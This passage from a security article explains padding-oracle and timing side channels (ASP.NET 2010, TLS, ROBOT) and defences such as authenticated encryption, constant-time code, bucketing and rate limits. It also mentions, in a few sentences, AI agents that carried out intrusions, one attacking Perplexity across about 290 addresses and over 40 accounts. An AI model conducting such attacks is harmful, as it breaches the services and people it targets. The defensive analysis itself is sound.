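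Hunt put the gap at about 0.03 milliseconds, which is tiny compared with the usual variation in internet delays. The conversion to milliseconds may be off, because the length of a stopwatch tick varies between computers, but the 10% doesn't depend on it. A bigger problem is that Hunt's "not found" request contained no encrypted data, so the server had nothing to decrypt. In a real attack the server would decrypt both of the messages being compared, and the gap might be smaller. Hunt acknowledged this and didn't attempt an attack. The experiment shows that the cause of an error can affect response time even when the error page is identical, but not that anyone could have exploited this gap over the internet.

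After Hunt added the random delay, the pattern disappeared from the graph. This is weak evidence that the delay works, because an attacker can average out random delays by repeating requests.

Whether the delay worked also depended on how the server delivered the error page. Older versions of ASP.NET could only redirect the browser to it, which took a second request. They sent the redirect immediately, so the attacker could time the redirect before any delay on the error page began. Newer versions could return the error page in reply to the original request, so the delay came before the attacker received anything. In that mode, Hunt notes, the error page arrived with status code 200, which normally means success. A program that relied on the code would have treated every failure as a success.

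Microsoft released the patch on 28 September, eleven days after the first warning. It made ASP.NET sign all the data it encrypted. The server attached a code computed with a secret key and checked the code when the data came back, so an attacker without the key couldn't produce a valid code for altered data. Microsoft then told site owners that they no longer needed the workaround. They could bring back separate, helpful error pages, so the patch inconvenienced legitimate users less than the uniform error had.

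### From two alerts to one

TLS was repaired in the same way, but more slowly. In TLS 1.0, the sender computed a message authentication code (MAC), a short check value made from the message and a secret key, then added padding and encrypted everything together. The receiver decrypted the message, checked the padding and then checked the code. TLS 1.0 defined a separate alert for each failure, "decryption failed" for bad padding and "bad record MAC" for a wrong code.

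In September 2001 Möller warned the group that maintained the protocol that the two alerts were "dangerous and arguably pointless". TLS encrypts its alerts, so an eavesdropper couldn't read them directly, but a server's log might reveal which one it had sent. That year the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk had proved that TLS's way of combining encryption and authentication was secure with this type of cipher. Möller also pointed out that this proof didn't hold if an attacker could tell the two failures apart.

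OpenSSL switched to a single alert in December 2001. However, the server computed the authentication code only when the padding was good, so bad padding produced a faster error. In February 2003 Brice Canvel published an attack that used this timing difference.

The attack got round TLS's limit of one guess per session by targeting email passwords, which appear in the same place in every session. Eric Rescorla, one of the editors of the TLS standard, estimated that an attacker making about 64 guesses for each of eight characters would need roughly 512 broken connections, plus repeats to average out the noise in the timing (reproduced in Ramzan, 2003, *OpenSSL Security Advisory*). An email program reconnects automatically, whereas a person would give up long before that. In the published demonstration, the attackers recovered an email password in about an hour.

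OpenSSL responded the same month by computing the authentication code even when the padding was wrong, which made the timing nearly uniform. Dierks and Rescorla added both countermeasures to version 1.1 of the standard in *The TLS Protocol* (2006). They acknowledged that a small timing difference remained, but wrote that it was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson exploited it in the Lucky Thirteen attack.

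Even settling on a single alert took years. Dierks and Rescorla required servers to send "bad record MAC" for bad padding in one paragraph and permitted "decryption failed" in the next. According to RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2006), the official list of corrections to internet standards, a reader reported the contradiction in May 2006 and an editor confirmed the correction in October 2009. Mozilla's encryption library was still sending "decryption failed" on TLS 1.0 connections when briansmith, in *NSS should not send the decryption_failed alert*, proposed a small code change to stop it.

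### Bleichenbacher's flaw after nineteen years

Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack targets the start of a TLS connection. In older versions of the protocol, the browser could choose a secret, pad it in a set format, encrypt it with the server's public RSA key and send it to the server. Both sides then derived their keys from the secret. If the server revealed whether a decrypted message had the right format, an attacker could record someone else's connection, send the server many altered copies of the encrypted secret and eventually decrypt the recording.

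TLS kept the format and made the errors uniform. When a server receives a badly formatted secret, it substitutes a random one and continues. The connection fails a step later because the two sides have different keys. An attacker who happens to send a well-formatted secret doesn't know what it contains, so that connection fails at the same step with the same alert.

In November 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young tested how well this worked in practice. Their scanner, described in *Return Of Bleichenbacher’s Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (2018), sent each server five encrypted secrets. One had the correct format, and each of the others broke the rules in a different way. A secure server should have reacted identically to all five. If a server did, the scanner repeated the test without the last two messages that a browser would normally send.

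About 28,000 of the million most popular websites, or 2.8%, reacted differently. Several scans combined showed that 27 of the top 100 had a vulnerable server, including Facebook and PayPal. Böck and colleagues call the figures rough estimates that both overcount and undercount. They attribute the low overall share to OpenSSL, the most widely used TLS library, which had implemented the countermeasure correctly. The top sites were vulnerable more often because many of them ran TLS on commercial network equipment, most often from F5.

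Many of the vulnerable servers could have passed a check that looked only at the content of their alerts. Some sent one alert for a valid secret and the same alert twice for an invalid one. Others reset the connection in one case and let it time out in the other.

Facebook's repair shows how easy it is to miss a signal. After Böck and colleagues sent the company a message they had signed using its server's private key, Facebook removed the difference between the server's responses within a week. When the researchers' scanner then left out the last two messages, the server waited for them if the secret had decrypted properly but closed the connection after certain padding errors. Facebook needed another week to fix that.

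The number of queries an attack needed depended on how the server checked the format. An improved version of Bleichenbacher's method needed about 10,000 queries on average against the most revealing type of server and about 18 million against the least revealing. A strict check that rejects more messages for more reasons is less useful to the attacker, because a refusal then gives less information about which rule the message broke.

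*The ROBOT Attack* (Böck, Somorovsky and Young) gives two reasons why the flaw lasted so long. Vendors hadn't tested their products for it, even though it was famous, and the countermeasures had become "incredibly complex". The first version of the countermeasures, in 1999, left unclear what a server should do about a wrong version number inside the secret, and in 2003 three researchers turned that into a new oracle. It also had servers generate the random secret only when the format was wrong, which took measurable time. Later versions of the standard added rules for both problems, and the section on countermeasures grew each time.

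Böck and colleagues recommend that servers stop accepting secrets encrypted with RSA, since modern browsers have other ways to agree on a key. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told them that only about 1% of its connections still used the method. Dropping it was a little harder for email, because some people read their mail on old Android phones that relied on it. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, does not include this method.

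A server that responds identically to every failure can still be at risk if it shares a key or certificate with one that doesn't. WhatsApp's main website was secure, but several of its other servers were vulnerable and had a certificate that was also valid for the main site. A fast enough attacker could have used those servers to impersonate the main site. Similarly, a sign-up page that reveals which usernames exist undermines a login page that hides them.

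### Rejecting altered messages first

The year after Möller's warning, Black and Urtubia (2002) asked in *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* whether a better padding rule would solve the problem. They compared eight rules, and with six of them a padding oracle still leaked information about the message. One of the six was quite strong because it counted almost every block as valid, so the oracle gave a useful answer only when the attacker had guessed the entire block. But an attacker who suspected that a letter opened with a standard greeting could still confirm it.

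Black and Urtubia's attacks worked because someone without the key could alter an encrypted message and predict how the decrypted text would change. They concluded that this, rather than padding, was the root problem. As long as it remained possible, they argued, new oracles would keep appearing wherever a system reacted to the contents. They recommended authenticated encryption, which makes a receiver reject any message that the key holder didn't produce.

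In one common form, the sender pads and encrypts the message, computes a tag (another name for the authentication code) from the encrypted text and a secret key, and sends the encrypted text with the tag. The receiver computes its own tag from the encrypted text it receives. If the two tags differ, it rejects the message without decrypting it or checking the padding. An attacker who alters the message needs a new tag, and a random guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right.

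TLS 1.0 differs mainly in the order of its checks. It also had an authentication code, but the receiver could check it only after processing the padding. When the receiver checks the tag first, it rejects every altered message for the same reason, so the rejection reveals practically nothing about the contents. In the formula for the minimum number of queries, I is then close to zero, which makes the minimum extremely large. Microsoft's 2010 patch worked on this principle, and TLS 1.3 permits only authenticated encryption for the data it carries.

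The protection still depends on correct code. *NET 10.0.7 Out-of-Band Security Update* (Bhandari, 2026) describes a flaw in ASP.NET Core, the successor to the framework that had the 2010 flaw. Several releases of its data-protection package could compute the tag over the wrong part of the message and then discard the result, so attackers could forge login cookies and decrypt some protected data. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40372* (2026) compares the two flaws and describes a similar padding oracle. Microsoft discovered the new flaw only because customers complained that an update had broken decryption. It released a fix in April 2026, but an attacker who had used a forged cookie to obtain a genuine access token could keep using it until the site changed its keys.

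### Hiding an oracle and removing it

A uniform error hides an oracle without removing it. The server still performs a check whose result depends on the secret, and the defender tries to make every visible consequence of that check look the same. Removing the oracle requires changing the system so that attackers can't get a secret-dependent answer.

| Case | Hiding the oracle | Removing the oracle |
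|---|---|---|
| Database injection | Same page for every database error | Send the visitor's input separately from the command |
| ASP.NET in 2010 | One error page and a random delay | Sign encrypted data and check the signature first |
| TLS traffic | One alert and nearly equal processing time | Authenticated encryption |
| TLS key exchange | Random secret in place of a malformed one | Stop accepting secrets encrypted with RSA |

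Hiding fails if the defender overlooks a single signal. In TLS alone, attackers and researchers found leaks in alerts, logs, processing times, duplicate messages, resets and timeouts, usually after someone had declared the previous leak closed. New code can reintroduce a leak, as one of Facebook's own modifications to OpenSSL did. Removal is easier to verify, since a tester can alter a message and see whether the server rejects it for a bad tag. The 2026 flaw shows that someone still has to run that test after each release.

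But hiding is often faster. In 2010 a site owner could change a configuration file on the day of the warning, while Microsoft took eleven days to release the patch. Removal may also require the vendor's help. Cisco had stopped selling one of the vulnerable products in the ROBOT survey and declined to repair it. The product supported only the vulnerable key exchange, so its owners could not remove the oracle without replacing the equipment.

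Hiding is also the only option for a login page, where the check is the whole purpose of the page.

### Success still looks different

A reader of Microsoft's 2010 advice objected that even uniform error pages would differ from the normal page, so an attacker could send a genuine request, then an altered one, and compare the replies. Another reader pointed out that a random delay on the error page would make this worse, because successes would then be faster than failures.

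The single error page helped against the published attack because an altered message almost always decrypted to nonsense, so the request failed with the same page whether or not the padding was correct. However, some applications ignore nonsense in a field and return the normal page. The attacker then sees the normal page when the padding is correct and the error page when it isn't, so the padding oracle works even if every error looks the same.

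Uniform errors are most useful when a guess has several unknown parts, like a username and a password. If the username is public and the secret is a four-digit code, the attacker only has to guess the code. That takes about 5,000 tries on average, with or without a uniform error, unless the site limits the number of tries.

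## Response times and deliberate delays

A login page that gives the same message for every failure can still reveal which usernames exist if it checks passwords only for real accounts, because it then takes longer to reject a real username. *Time Trial* (Mayer and Sandin, 2014) uses such a page as a basic example of a timing leak.

The gap can be large because password checks are slow on purpose. Sites store a scrambled form of each password, and the scrambling takes a lot of computation so that someone who steals the list can test guesses only slowly. Suppose the check takes 100 milliseconds (ms) and everything else takes 5 ms. The site then refuses an unknown name after 5 ms and a real name after 105 ms.

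### Noise, deadlines and slowing down

People use the word "delay" for three defences against attackers who learn from differences in response time. A random delay adds noise, which makes the differences harder to see. A fixed response time removes them by holding every reply until a set time after the request arrived. A constant delay adds the same wait to every reply, which slows an attacker's guessing but leaves the differences unchanged.

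| Defence | Reply to an unknown name | Reply to a real name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 ms | 105 ms |
| Random delay of 0 to 100 ms | 5 to 105 ms | 105 to 205 ms |
| Constant delay of 200 ms | 205 ms | 305 ms |
| Fixed response time of 300 ms | 300 ms | 300 ms |

In this example the random delay achieves almost nothing, because the two ranges barely overlap and a single reply is usually enough to tell them apart. The constant delay hides nothing either. In *On Aggregation of Information in Timing Attacks*, Rakotonirina and Köpf model an attacker who only compares the times of different requests, as real attackers generally do. Adding the same amount to every time doesn't change what such an attacker learns.

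### How many measurements an attacker needs

Suppose the site checks a dummy password whenever a name doesn't exist. Most of the gap disappears, but perhaps 1 ms remains because the server loads a few more records for a real account. Response times over the internet also vary at random (jitter). If the jitter has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5 ms, an attacker learns almost nothing about a 1 ms gap from one reply but can still find it by averaging many.

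If the attacker times n replies for each of two names, each average has a typical error of s/√n, where s is the jitter. The difference between the two averages has a typical error, or standard error, of s × √(2/n). For a real difference d to stand out, it should be about three times as large as that:

d = 3 × s × √(2/n), so n = 18 × s² / d²

With d = 1 ms and s = 5 ms, the attacker needs about 450 measurements for each name. An attacker who sets the threshold at 0.5 ms will still misjudge about one name in fifteen, and would need more measurements to do better.

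A random delay of 0 to 100 ms, with every value equally likely, has a standard deviation of 100/√12, or about 29 ms. The variances of independent sources of noise add, so s² rises from 25 to about 858, and n rises to about 15,000. The attacker needs about 34 times as many requests, while the delay slows replies by 50 ms on average. The agent that attacked Perplexity sent about 60 requests a second during its burst. At that rate, comparing two names would take 15 seconds without the delay and a little over eight minutes with it.

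The number of measurements an attacker needs grows with the square of s, so doubling the random delay roughly quadruples it. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) gave the same rule. In its example, an attack that succeeds with 1,000 measurements when the noise is 10 ms needs 10 million after a random delay with a standard deviation of one second is added. The average delay would have to be several seconds to produce that standard deviation, and Kocher still didn't consider this level of protection adequate for a cryptographic key.

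The rule also squares d, so shrinking the difference is just as effective and doesn't make users wait. Cutting the difference from 1 ms to 0.1 ms raises the requirement from 450 to 45,000. A random delay would have to run up to about 170 ms to do the same.

The example overstates the protection because attackers can do better than plain averaging. Jitter is lopsided because a busy router can delay a packet for a long time, but no packet arrives faster than the network allows. The fastest replies therefore vary much less than the average. Crosby, Wallach and Riedi (2009), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, designed filters that greatly reduce the effect of jitter. Their box test compares only the measurements between two chosen percentiles for each request.

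*Timeless Timing Attacks*, a 2020 paper by Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, measured how much this helps. On a connection within Europe with jitter of about 1 ms, the box test needed 2,926 requests in total to detect a difference of 20 microseconds (µs, millionths of a second). By the rule above, averaging would have needed about 95,000. A random delay of 0 to 100 ms probably loses some of its value in the same way, because the delay is sometimes close to zero and an attacker can focus on the fastest replies.

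### The smallest difference anyone can measure

In 2003, Brumley and Boneh's *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* tested on the Stanford campus whether an attacker could time a web server precisely enough to matter. Many engineers had thought this impossible because the many programs running on a server would hide any small difference in timing. The target server was half a mile from the attacking computer, with three routers in between. It used OpenSSL, and the time it took to decrypt a message depended slightly on how the message compared with a secret factor of the server's private key.

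They recovered a 1,024-bit key in about two hours, using about 1.4 million queries. They only had to find 256 bits of the factor, since a known algorithm supplies the rest, so each query yielded about 0.0002 bits on average. A total timing difference of about 1 ms across 400 slightly different messages, or roughly 2.5 µs per message, was enough to determine a bit.

Six years later, Crosby and colleagues could measure timing differences of 15 to 100 µs across the internet and 100 nanoseconds (ns, billionths of a second) on a local network. Network jitter was the main reason for the gap, and the 2020 paper by Van Goethem and colleagues describes a way to avoid it.

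The attack sends two requests in a single network packet, so both reach the server at the same moment. The server works on them at the same time and sends back whichever reply is ready first. The attacker looks only at the order of the replies. Delays on the way to the server affect both requests equally, and delays on the way back don't change the order in which the server numbered its packets, so only variation inside the server can affect the result.

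Van Goethem and colleagues tested the method of comparing the order of replies from Belgium, against nine rented servers in Europe, the United States and South-East Asia. With about 40,000 pairs of requests, they could detect a difference of 100 ns at least 95% of the time. With ordinary timing, the smallest difference they could detect over the internet was 10 µs. That took 23,220 requests within Europe, while comparing the order of replies detected the same difference with 11 pairs. The method also worked over Tor, an anonymity network that relays traffic through several computers, where jitter was about thirty times the usual level and the smallest detectable difference was 1 µs.

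The test pages only waited for a set time, which favours the attacker because a real application adds its own timing variation. With Apache, a web server program that does more work per request, the limit rose from 100 to 500 ns. The attack also needs a server that handles several requests from one packet at once. HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's protocol, allows this, and about 37% of home pages used it at the time.

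Still, the paper includes an attack on a real site, HackerOne, where researchers report security flaws to companies. The site took slightly longer to answer a search that found something than one that found nothing. An attacker who lured a company's manager to a malicious page could use this difference to learn whether a given word appeared in the company's private reports, with fewer than 20 pairs of requests. HackerOne had received eight reports of this timing leak, but paid a reward only for the one by Van Goethem and colleagues, because it was the first to demonstrate a feasible attack.

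They also attacked a login method for office Wi-Fi networks, whose timing leak researchers had thought impossible to exploit against a server. Each pair of requests eliminated about a third of the wrong passwords, so about 40 pairs gave an 86% chance of finding the right password in a list of 14 million. Each pair revealed about 0.6 bits, nearly ten times the average per query to a padding oracle.

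*Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023) made progress mainly through better statistics. It examined a form of Bleichenbacher's attack on RSA that relies on timing instead of different error messages. Kario's test program sent prepared messages in random order, with no information about which kind each message was, then compared groups of replies measured close together. Slow changes in the server's speed affect the whole group and so largely cancel out. This revealed a difference of just under 30 ns in OpenSSL, on a computer specially tuned for the test.

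An update, *Side-channel leakage verification using statistical approach* (Kario, 2025), reports reliably measuring differences of less than 1 ns over an ordinary office network and lists over 35 other vulnerable implementations. It also criticises the box test, which, like the sample-size rule above, assumes that measurements are independent. In practice, one request changes the contents of the processor's caches and its speed, which affects the next request. When Kario used the standard methods on OpenSSL, the results didn't repeat.

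| Year | Source | Connection | Smallest difference measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Brumley and Boneh | Campus network | About 2.5 µs per message |
| 2009 | Crosby and colleagues | Internet | 15 to 100 µs |
| 2009 | Crosby and colleagues | Local network | 100 ns |
| 2020 | Van Goethem and colleagues | Internet, ordinary timing | 10 µs |
| 2020 | Van Goethem and colleagues | Internet, order of replies | 100 ns |
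| 2025 | Kario | Office network | Less than 1 ns |

These are laboratory limits, and Kario's quality testing took up to 2 billion measurements of each kind of message. Attacks on ordinary websites seem to need much larger differences. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) mentions recent practical web attacks by Kettle that distinguished differences down to 200 µs, 2,000 times the limit that Van Goethem and colleagues reached. The precision of web attacks may improve. Crosby and colleagues treated the effect of a busy server as extra jitter on top of the processing time, whereas *Queuing for Secrets* (November 2026) models how a server divides its time among the requests it is handling. It reports an attack that copes better with changes in load and is significantly more precise, even on real websites.

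Defenders can run the same calculations on their own systems. *SILENT* (2025) describes a test on a login page that takes 10,000 initial measurements, compares a known username with unknown ones, and estimates how many measurements an attacker would need. The estimates were slightly too low, and they became less reliable over the internet. But even a rough estimate is useful, because a site can compare it with the number of tries it allows.

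### Constant-time code

The most thorough fix is constant-time code, whose running time doesn't depend on the secret. *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing* (Terauchi and Antonopoulos, 2019) illustrates the problem with a program that compares a guess with a stored secret one bit at a time and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker can tell from the running time how many bits at the start of the guess were right, and can therefore recover a 128-bit secret in at most 128 queries. A constant-time version compares all 128 bits every time and gives its answer only at the end.

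It is hard to make code take the same time for every input. Kocher warned that compilers, memory caches and processor instructions can introduce timing differences that aren't visible in the program's text. Brumley and Boneh pointed out that a compiler (the tool that turns a program into machine instructions) may remove a dummy calculation because nothing uses its result. In one of their tests, adding six instructions that did nothing changed the size of the timing gap and, for one bit of the key, reversed its direction.

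Error handling is a common source of timing leaks. In one Python encryption library that Kario tested, a badly formatted message raised an exception (an error report), and the time to handle it differed from that of a normal return by about 7.5 µs. About 100 measurements were enough to tell the two apart. In GnuTLS, another encryption library, the likely cause of the leak was a line that wrote debugging information to a log. Kario tested a version without that line and found no timing difference after 34 million connections for each of 31 kinds of message.

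Mozilla's encryption library now avoids the error by substituting a made-up message, as TLS servers do with a malformed secret. It computes this message from the encrypted message and the private key. The change cut the timing difference from about 5 µs to 60 ns. By the sample-size rule, detecting a difference 83 times smaller takes nearly 7,000 times as many measurements. Kario thinks the remaining 60 ns probably came from general-purpose arithmetic code, which drops a number's leading zeros and so handles small numbers faster.

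OpenSSL had a similar problem. Its developers had made the central calculation constant-time, but the code around it leaked. Earlier researchers had missed this because they tested only the central calculation. Kario also found a leak in the way OpenSSL generated digital signatures, and fixing it meant changing three parts of the code. Some of the bugs appeared only on some types of processor.

A typical web application is much larger than an encryption library, a small program that experts examine closely, and it depends on components from many suppliers. Van Goethem and colleagues call constant-time execution the most effective countermeasure, but they consider it virtually impossible for some complex applications. Defenders of those applications have to control when replies leave the server instead.

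### Random delays against paired requests

Van Goethem and colleagues propose adding a small random delay to requests that arrive together, to counter the attack that compares the order of replies. A delay of 0 to 3.5 ms adds about 1.7 ms on average and has a standard deviation of 1 ms, similar to the jitter on a connection within Europe. The delay only restores the protection that network jitter used to give, so an attacker who sends enough requests could still detect timing differences of around 10 µs.

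In a simulation of 237 million requests recorded from over 2 million web servers, about 91% arrived close enough together to need the delay. But an attacker learns little by comparing two tasks that take very different times anyway, and a fixed image or style file seldom reveals a secret. Leaving out both cases cut the share to 21%, and two-thirds of the servers would have had to delay at most 5% of their requests.

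### Holding every reply until a deadline

With a fixed response time, the server starts a timer when a request arrives, does the work and holds the reply until a set time, such as 300 ms, has passed. If the work always finishes within that time, the response time no longer depends on how long the work took.

The deadline has to be longer than the slowest case. Brumley and Boneh made this point about RSA, where every decryption must take as long as the slowest possible one or timing can still leak the key. It is harder to set a long enough deadline for a web server, because a busy server occasionally takes many times longer than usual. Suppose it misses the deadline for 2% of requests with a real username and never for an unknown one. One late reply is then enough to identify a real name, and an attacker who keeps trying that name will get one about every 50 tries. A longer deadline reduces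 the risk but makes everyone wait longer. An attacker might also cause late replies by keeping the server busy.

Holding a reply until a set time may not fully hide how long the calculation took. Kocher noted that when a calculation finishes early, the system may respond to other requests more quickly or use less power while it waits for the timer. Someone who can observe those changes can still estimate the calculation time.

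### Releasing replies only at set times

Bucketing adds less delay by releasing replies only at a few set times, such as 100, 200, 400 and 800 ms after the request. Quick replies still go out fairly early. An attacker sees only four possible times, so the timing of each reply carries at most two bits of information.

Rounding of this kind has one advantage over noise. *PhotoFinish* (2026), a paper about measuring tiny delays inside processors, notes that averaging can't recover a timing difference if both times always round to the same value. If a server finishes in 104 ms for an unknown name and 105 ms for a real one, both replies leave at 200 ms, so repeating the request doesn't help the attacker. Averaging does help if the work finishes close to a release time, because random variation then makes some replies miss it, and how often that happens depends on the name. A random delay before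 the release time can therefore make the leak worse.

Restricting a server to a few possible response times doesn't by itself limit the total leak. Terauchi and Antonopoulos describe a server with only two release times that replies early or late depending on the value of whichever bit of the secret the attacker asks about, so the attacker can recover a 128-bit secret in 128 queries.

In their example of the comparison that stops at the first mismatch, bucketing works much better. With four release times and a 128-bit secret, the timing reveals only how many 32-bit blocks at the start of the guess are correct. The attacker therefore has to guess 32 bits at once instead of one, and has less than a 50% chance of finding the whole secret even after 2 billion queries. Without bucketing, 128 queries are enough. Constant-time code still gives far more protection than bucketing.

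Bucketing gives stronger guarantees when an attacker can't influence the timing by choosing the input. Cryptographic code can prevent that influence with blinding, the randomising step described earlier. Brumley and Boneh preferred blinding to the other defences, and it slows decryption by 2% to 10%. *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks* (Köpf and Dürmuth, 2009) combines blinding with bucketing and gives an upper limit on how much can still leak.

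Since the attacker doesn't know which input the server really worked on, only the number of replies at each release time can reveal anything, not their order. With b release times and n replies, each of those numbers is between 0 and n, so there are at most (n + 1)^b combinations and the timing can reveal at most b × log₂(n + 1) bits. For five release times and a million replies, the limit is about 100 bits, well below the 256 that Brumley and Boneh needed for their key. Doubling the number of replies adds only five bits. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, later tightened such limits and proved that a secure public-key encryption system stays secure against timing attacks if it uses both blinding and bucketing.

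Ordinary web applications can't use blinding, because the server has to look up the username that the visitor actually typed. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a more general approach, in which a mitigator delays a program's output without relying on details of how the program works. The mitigator can keep the timing leak within any chosen limit, but stricter limits make the system slower.

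The same researchers, Zhang, Askarov and Myers, applied the idea to websites a year later in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*. The mitigator predicts how long each type of request will take and releases the reply at the predicted time. If the reply isn't ready by then, the mitigator doubles its prediction and uses the longer time from then on. The attacker learns something only when a prediction fails, and this can't happen often. After 19 doublings, a prediction that started at 1 ms is longer than the five minutes that Firefox would wait for a reply.

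In a test on a real web page that needed 49 requests to load, with the requests sorted into seven types, this mitigation increased the loading time by about 30%. The timing could leak at most 850 bits over 100,000 requests, or 0.0085 bits per request. Ten times as many requests would raise that total by only about 20%. Using just two types gives an attacker less to learn, but the page then took almost three times as long to load as it did with no mitigation.

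A limit of 850 bits is useful for protecting one long key but not a list of usernames. Rakotonirina and Köpf point out that a single timing measurement may be enough to reveal a secret with only two possible values. Whether a username exists is such a secret, so 850 bits could in principle be enough to check 850 names.

A login page needs to take the same time to refuse real and unknown usernames. A dummy password check for unknown names keeps the work similar, and sending every refusal at a set deadline hides the remaining difference. The deadline can apply to refusals alone, because a successful login is obvious from the page that follows. Users then wait a fraction of a second longer only when they mistype their password.

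## Rate limits and the cost of trying

Each refusal of a wrong password rules out one possibility, even if the login page always uses the same message and the same delay. An attacker who can keep guessing will eventually get in, so most sites also limit the number or rate of tries.

A *rate limit* caps how many requests one client, account or address may make in a given time, such as ten a minute. A *lockout* refuses further tries after a set number of failures, for a fixed time or until someone unlocks the account. A *progressive delay* makes the sender wait longer after each failure. *AC-7 Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, a copy of a US government security control, lets each organisation choose between lockouts and delays and set its own numbers. MITRE's catalogue lists the lack of such measures as a flaw, which CIRCL's copy of the entry, *Improper Restriction of Excessive Authentication Attempts*,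 defines as a failure to prevent repeated failed logins "within a short time frame".

If a progressive delay starts at one second and doubles with each failure, a customer who mistypes a password three times waits seven seconds in all. Ten failures mean a total wait of 17 minutes, and twenty mean 12 days. A real site would probably cap the delay so that an attacker couldn't make the account's owner wait for weeks. With a cap of 15 minutes, an attacker gets about 96 tries a day.

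### What a limit counts

The web's protocol treats each request separately, so a site has to decide which requests to add together before it can limit them.

Many limits count requests from each internet address, which stops a single computer, but attackers often use several addresses. In May 2026 the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion led by an AI agent that used 11, according to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*. The agent that attacked Perplexity used about 290. If it had spread its burst of 48,000 requests evenly over them, each address would have sent about 13 requests a minute, a rate many sites would accept from an ordinary visitor.

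A limit can also count failures against the account under attack, whichever address the guesses come from, which is why lockouts suit login pages. But an attacker can try one common password on each of many accounts without reaching the limit on any of them. Limits on the account that *sends* the requests are weaker still if accounts are easy to create, and the Perplexity agent used more than 40 accounts.

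A limit on failures per session, which TLS 1.0 effectively had, doesn't protect a secret that repeats across sessions, such as an email password.

A service-wide limit counts everyone's requests together, so switching addresses or accounts doesn't help the attacker. But the limit has to be high enough for all the real customers, and an attacker who reaches it shuts them out too. A site can partly avoid this problem by counting only one rare kind of failure. The 2010 attack on ASP.NET needed thousands of decryption errors, which ordinary browsers seldom cause, so a low site-wide limit on those errors would have affected few visitors.

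### Bits per query times queries

The most that an attacker can learn is a product:

information leaked = bits per query × queries allowed

A padding oracle attack takes 2,048 queries to recover a 128-bit block, so each query yields 1/16 of a bit. If the server changed the key after 100 queries, the attacker would get about 6 bits, less than one byte.

Attackers can make more queries by using more addresses or waiting longer, but neither increases the information they get from each query. Reducing the information each reply leaks therefore holds up better than rate limiting against attackers with many addresses or plenty of time.

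On a login page, a lockout caps the attacker's chance of success, and a uniform error message increases the number of tries needed to reach that cap. Take the earlier example of 1,000 possible names and 1,000 possible passwords, and suppose the site locks each name after 100 wrong passwords. If the error messages reveal whether a name exists, the attacker finds the real name in at most 1,000 tries and then has 100 tries at its password, a 10% chance of success for about 1,100 tries in total. With a uniform error, the attacker needs 100 tries on every name, or 100,000 in total, for the same 10% chance.

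A rate limit without a lockout only slows an attacker down. At ten requests a minute, the 2,048 queries take 3.4 hours. If the site limits each address separately and the attacker spreads the queries over 50 addresses, the queries take 4 minutes.

### The race with detection

Extra hours help the defender only if something useful happens during them, such as the key changing, the vendor releasing a patch, or somebody noticing the attack.

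Suppose, for illustration, that defenders notice attacks at a constant rate, after an hour on average. The chance that an attack goes unnoticed for *t* hours is then e^(−t), where e is about 2.718.

| Requests a minute, all addresses together | Time for 2,048 queries | Chance of staying unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 hours | Practically none |
| 10 | 3.4 hours | 3% |
| 100 | 20 minutes | 71% |
| 500 (50 addresses at 10 each) | 4 minutes | 93% |
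| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 97% |

A defender can also work backwards from a target chance of detection to a rate limit. For the attacker to have only a 1% chance of staying unseen, the attack has to last 4.6 hours, so the site can allow about 7 requests a minute from all of the attacker's addresses combined. If defenders take a day on average to notice, the limit falls to about 18 requests an hour. Faster detection therefore lets a site set higher limits for everyone.

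The constant detection rate is the weakest assumption, because an attack that sends 1,000 requests a minute is usually more conspicuous than one that sends ten. Suppose instead that each request has a 1 in 2,000 chance of giving the attacker away. The attacker then has a 36% chance of completing 2,048 queries undetected, and a rate limit doesn't change that. Halving the bits each query reveals doubles the number of queries needed and cuts the chance to 13%. Real monitoring probably falls between the two cases.

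The calculation also assumes that an attack stops as soon as responders notice it. If they need another 30 minutes to stop it, an attack that takes less than 30 minutes succeeds however quickly they notice. At ten requests a minute, the attacker has to go unnoticed for the first 2.9 hours, which happens about 5% of the time. Slowing an attacker therefore has some value even when detection depends only on the number of requests, because it gives responders time to act on an alert.

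### Lohn's models of layered defence

Most systems have more than one defence. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models how many layers of defence are needed if AI makes it cheap to launch huge numbers of varied attacks. Earlier automated attacks mostly repeated one technique, so a defence that stopped one copy stopped them all.

In Lohn's delay model, each defence slows the attacker and gives defenders a chance to notice, so no single defence has to stop the attack. The probability that an attacker gets past all n defences undetected is e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which defenders detect an attacker at each defence and τ is the time an attacker takes to overcome one defence.

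The formula gives the 3% in the table above for one defence, a detection rate of one an hour and a τ of 3.4 hours. A second defence of the same kind cuts it to 0.1%. Rate limits and lockouts raise τ. Lohn lists both, along with human approval for risky actions, as ways defenders can choose to slow things down. Since the formula multiplies τ by n, doubling the time it takes to get past each defence has the same effect as doubling the number of defences.

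If N separate attacks each face n defences, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N. When λτ is 1, an attacker takes as long to overcome a defence as defenders take on average to notice. In that case, about 20 defences keep the chance near 0.1% against a million attacks, and about 35 are enough against a trillion. If AI makes both sides faster by the same factor, λτ stays the same, but attackers can fit more attacks into a year.

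Lohn's blockade model instead assumes that each defence either holds or fails. If each defence fails with probability p, all n fail with probability p^n. Ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance that any of five attacks succeeds at about 0.1%, and 27 such defences do the same for five million attacks. In both models, adding relatively few defences offsets a very large increase in attacks.

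The models treat each defence as a separate obstacle. Lohn points out that a web service open to the internet may have fewer defences than an office network. For example, a login page with a password check and a rate limit has about two defences.

### Attackers that learn

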